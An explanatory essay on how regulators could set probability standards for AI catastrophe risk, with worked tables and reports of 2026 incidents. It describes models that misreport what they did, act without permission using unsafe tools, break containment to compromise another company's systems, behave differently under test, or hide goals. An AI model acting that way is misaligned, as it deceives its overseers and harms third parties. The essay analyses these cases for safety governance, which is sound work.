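| What a near miss in testing triggers | Withdrawal of the estimate | A higher rate | A new weighing |

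The developer can't release the model under any of the rules, but the reasons differ. The strong form only stops it from writing "will not happen". It could still argue that the risk is acceptable, although its estimate is at the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, and its upper bound is ten times higher. Under the budget, the upper bound alone would use up the allowance for 500 releases. The official who weighs the risk is the closest to approving, since better evidence could lead her to release the model unchanged.

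Now suppose the developer makes a much stronger claim. It estimates the probability at 10^-6, and the official is 99% confident that this is right. She gives a 1% chance to the possibility that the safety argument is wrong and the true figure is 10^-3, which becomes the upper bound. Her overall probability is then

0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

The deaths and lives saved remain the same, and these figures are invented as well.

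| Estimate 10^-6, upper bound 10^-3 | Exclude it | Count it as rare | Weigh it by its stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the safety case may make | "Will not happen", but only if the official has no doubt about the estimate | About 1 in 90,000 comparable releases would end in catastrophe | The release carries about 0.1 expected deaths, and perhaps 10 |
| Missing evidence | A lower estimate with less doubt, such as 5 × 10^-7 with a 1 in 2,000 chance of error | Minor failures and near misses that could confirm or correct the rate | Nothing that is likely to change the decision |
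| Decision | Refuse to treat the catastrophe as excluded, because the overall probability is eleven times too high | Approve, because the release uses about half its share | Approve, because even the upper bound costs fewer than 50 lives |
| Conditions on a release | If the claim later passes, no new tools or uses without a fresh safety case | A maximum number of queries, and prompt reports to whoever keeps the budget | An emergency plan, and any other precaution worth its cost |
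| What a near miss triggers | Withdrawal of the claim and of any approval based on it | A revised rate, and suspension if it exceeds the share | A new weighing, which may let the release continue |

The stronger claim changes two of the three decisions. The developer still can't exclude the catastrophe, because the official's 1% doubt adds ten times as much risk as the estimate does.

Suppose only the severity changes, and the catastrophe would kill a billion people. The expected deaths from the release are then 1,000 even if the developer's estimate is correct, and about 11,000 by the official's overall probability. Someone who weighs the risk must now refuse, since the benefit is still 50 lives. The other two columns stay the same. A regulator who relied on the budget alone would approve the release, so a budget for catastrophes needs a separate, smaller allowance for the worst ones.

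### After a near miss

The near miss in the last row of each table may not be improbable enough to discredit the developer's estimate, because a near miss is always more probable than the catastrophe it resembles.

Suppose the developer reached the estimate of 10^-6 by multiplying a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model attempts a certain forbidden action during the window by a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards then fail. If the safety argument is wrong, the chance of an attempt is 1 in 10, which gives the upper bound of 10^-3. Now suppose the model attempts the action and the safeguards stop it.

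Under the strong form, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 doesn't require the developer to give up its estimate at Borel's level, which is a hundred times lower, but does at Bernoulli's 999 in 1,000. The developer should therefore announce two levels before the release, a very low one for excluding catastrophes and a higher one for rejecting its own estimates, because with only the low level it could suffer a near miss and keep its claim.

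Someone who counts failures would revise the rate. Before the attempt, the official gave the worse possibility a 1% chance. An attempt is 1,000 times more probable if that possibility is true, so she should now give it a 91% chance. This raises the probability of a catastrophe in the next window from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 1,100. That would use up about 45 shares of the budget, so the regulator should suspend the model.

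Someone who weighs the risk might keep the model in use. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the near miss raises the expected deaths from about 0.1 to 9, still fewer than the 50 lives saved. She would want to know whether a cheap precaution could prevent most of those nine expected deaths, but she wouldn't have to withdraw the model because of the near miss alone. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, she would have refused to release the model even before the near miss.

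OpenAI combined parts of these responses after an incident in September 2026. When safeguards failed during a training run, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 and added new safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞. This resembles a temporary withdrawal followed by a new assessment. The report mentions no revised probability, so an outsider can't tell how much safer the company thought training had become.

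### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which attributed the reasons to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it does what people want. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

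OpenAI could make this decision without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It only had to notice that a new model misbehaved more often than the old one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. All three standards for catastrophes could in principle have permitted the release, since a model can be unpleasant or unreliable without being likely to kill thousands of people.

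In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He says nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell such a car, but also that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, but engineers know how brake failures lead to crashes and have many crashes to study. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an agent's unauthorized action might lead to a catastrophe.

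Suppose the model in the shared example works as an agent, carries out 90 million tasks during the window, and exceeds its authority in 1 task out of 10,000, for a total of 9,000 unauthorized actions. For the overall chance of a catastrophe to stay at 0.1%, each of these actions can have at most a 1 in 9 million chance of causing one. If none of the 9,000 causes a catastrophe, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance per action is below 1 in 3,000. If the chance were 1 in 3,000, the developer should expect three catastrophes in the next window. Thousands of harmless incidents are therefore very weak evidence that a catastrophe is improbable enough.

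Reducing common misbehavior may also leave the catastrophe as likely as before. A developer that halves the number of unauthorized actions halves the danger only if the actions it prevents are as dangerous as those that remain. A model with a hidden goal might behave well on nearly all tasks and do harm in one unusual situation. In the same collection of reactions, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argues that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily address the underlying cause, so he wants evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests.

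Common misbehavior can still affect the decision by weakening the evidence for a small estimate. If a model misreports its own actions, assessors have less reason to trust any safety argument that relies on those reports. Suppose this raised the official's doubt about the argument in the second table from 1% to 5%. Her overall probability would rise to about 5 × 10^-5, more than twice the release's share of the budget, and the regulator would have to refuse the release even though no catastrophe or near miss had happened.

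How testers find misbehavior also limits what they can infer from it. In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways of testing whether models behave as intended: fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that search deliberately for violations. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* that the results of the deliberate search depend on the searchers' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. A violation found this way proves that a failure is possible, so it can refute a claim to have excluded that failure.

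According to the same report, tests can make models look worse than they are. In a recent OpenAI study, models more prone to think about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Test results may therefore err in either direction.

### When safeguards do not hold

In 2026, several developers' models took unauthorized actions despite safeguards that people had assumed would hold, which tested the assumptions behind safety cases more directly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's models went beyond their intended boundaries "despite existing controls" and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed.

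None of this was a catastrophe as the frameworks define it. But if a safety case had ruled out such a breach, its developer would have to give up that claim and check every other claim that relied on the same safeguards. OpenAI has since said it can't depend on isolation alone. It now uses four layers of protection, which 日本時事新聞 lists as aligning the model, isolating it, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring its behavior.

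The value of the extra layers depends on whether they fail together. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail one time in 10,000. If instead a model that gets past the first layer has an even chance of getting past each of the other three, all four fail about one time in 80. The incidents make independence harder to assume, because the models that defeat one safeguard tend to be the most capable.

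It is hard to turn the incidents into a rate. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he says show a "loss of control". Mowshowitz mentions "tens of thousands of incidents" in connection with a request by Florida's attorney general for an emergency court order against the company. The totals probably differ so much because they rely on different definitions of an incident. Neither total comes with the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so 80 incidents could mean one in every thousand runs or one in every million.

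### Should the limit be a number?

Developers have a reasonable case for relying on judgment. Their tests show what a model has done, and OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities because users may find better ways to draw them out. A single probability could hide this uncertainty, whereas experts who judge all the evidence can consider how reliable each test was. OpenAI also argues that new capabilities bring new complexity, so a limit suited to one generation of models may not suit the next. Feakins and colleagues, who think engineers should keep revising a safety case, oppose hard standards for similar reasons.

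Anthropic's case is partly about competition. According to Mowshowitz, the company fears that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the world could become less safe. A fixed limit that applied only to Anthropic might have that effect.

Mowshowitz accepts that nobody knows where all the limits should be, but he thinks flexibility defeats the purpose of a public commitment. Under its old safety levels, Anthropic had to do what it had promised even when this became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, it promises a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. A company that badly wants to release a model can always persuade itself that its argument is good enough. Two of the scientists in the Science Media Centre's collection want an outside check. Barez wants independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis wants enforceable rules set by governments.

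Mowshowitz reports a dispute about OpenAI's training that comes close to the three positions, although nobody in it mentions Cournot's principle. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks OpenAI's attitude is to continue training and try to minimize incidents, which means tolerating rare failures. Heelan himself wants the failure excluded, and thinks the company shouldn't train without a guarantee that training will not interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz considers the stakes, and answers that some interference might be acceptable if OpenAI could and did pay for the damage, but that unlimited damage would be a different matter.

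Some proposals include numbers, but not for the probability of a catastrophe. In December 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Such a limit could determine when a developer needs a safety case, but not how improbable the catastrophe in that safety case must be.

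A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in the United States would have independent evaluators look for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to UA.News, they would have 72 hours to notify the Department of Commerce of such a risk, and the department would have to ask a judge in the District of Columbia to halt the release. The judge would have to decide how probable an "imminent" catastrophe must be. A 1 in 1,000 chance over 90 days is hardly imminent in ordinary language, so a court might permit the release in the first table, even though none of the three standards would approve it as it stands.

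The developers' objection is much weaker against a range than against a single precise figure. A range such as "one in a million, but possibly 1 in 1,000" conveys more uncertainty than "low" does, and an official can use it to check whether the uncertainty affects her decision. OpenAI says that it already estimates the severity and probability of harm for several kinds of risk. If those estimates are numerical, the company could publish ranges without any new science, although it might have to explain some uncomfortable figures.

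The critics can't rely on a threshold alone, because a company that is allowed to choose its own argument could also choose an estimate just below the limit. Only someone with access to the evidence can catch this. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its work. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

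The researcher Sydney Von Arx told public radio that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time. Until it does, the assessors can check particular claims about a model's behavior, but they may not hear from employees who know of a problem that the safety case leaves out.
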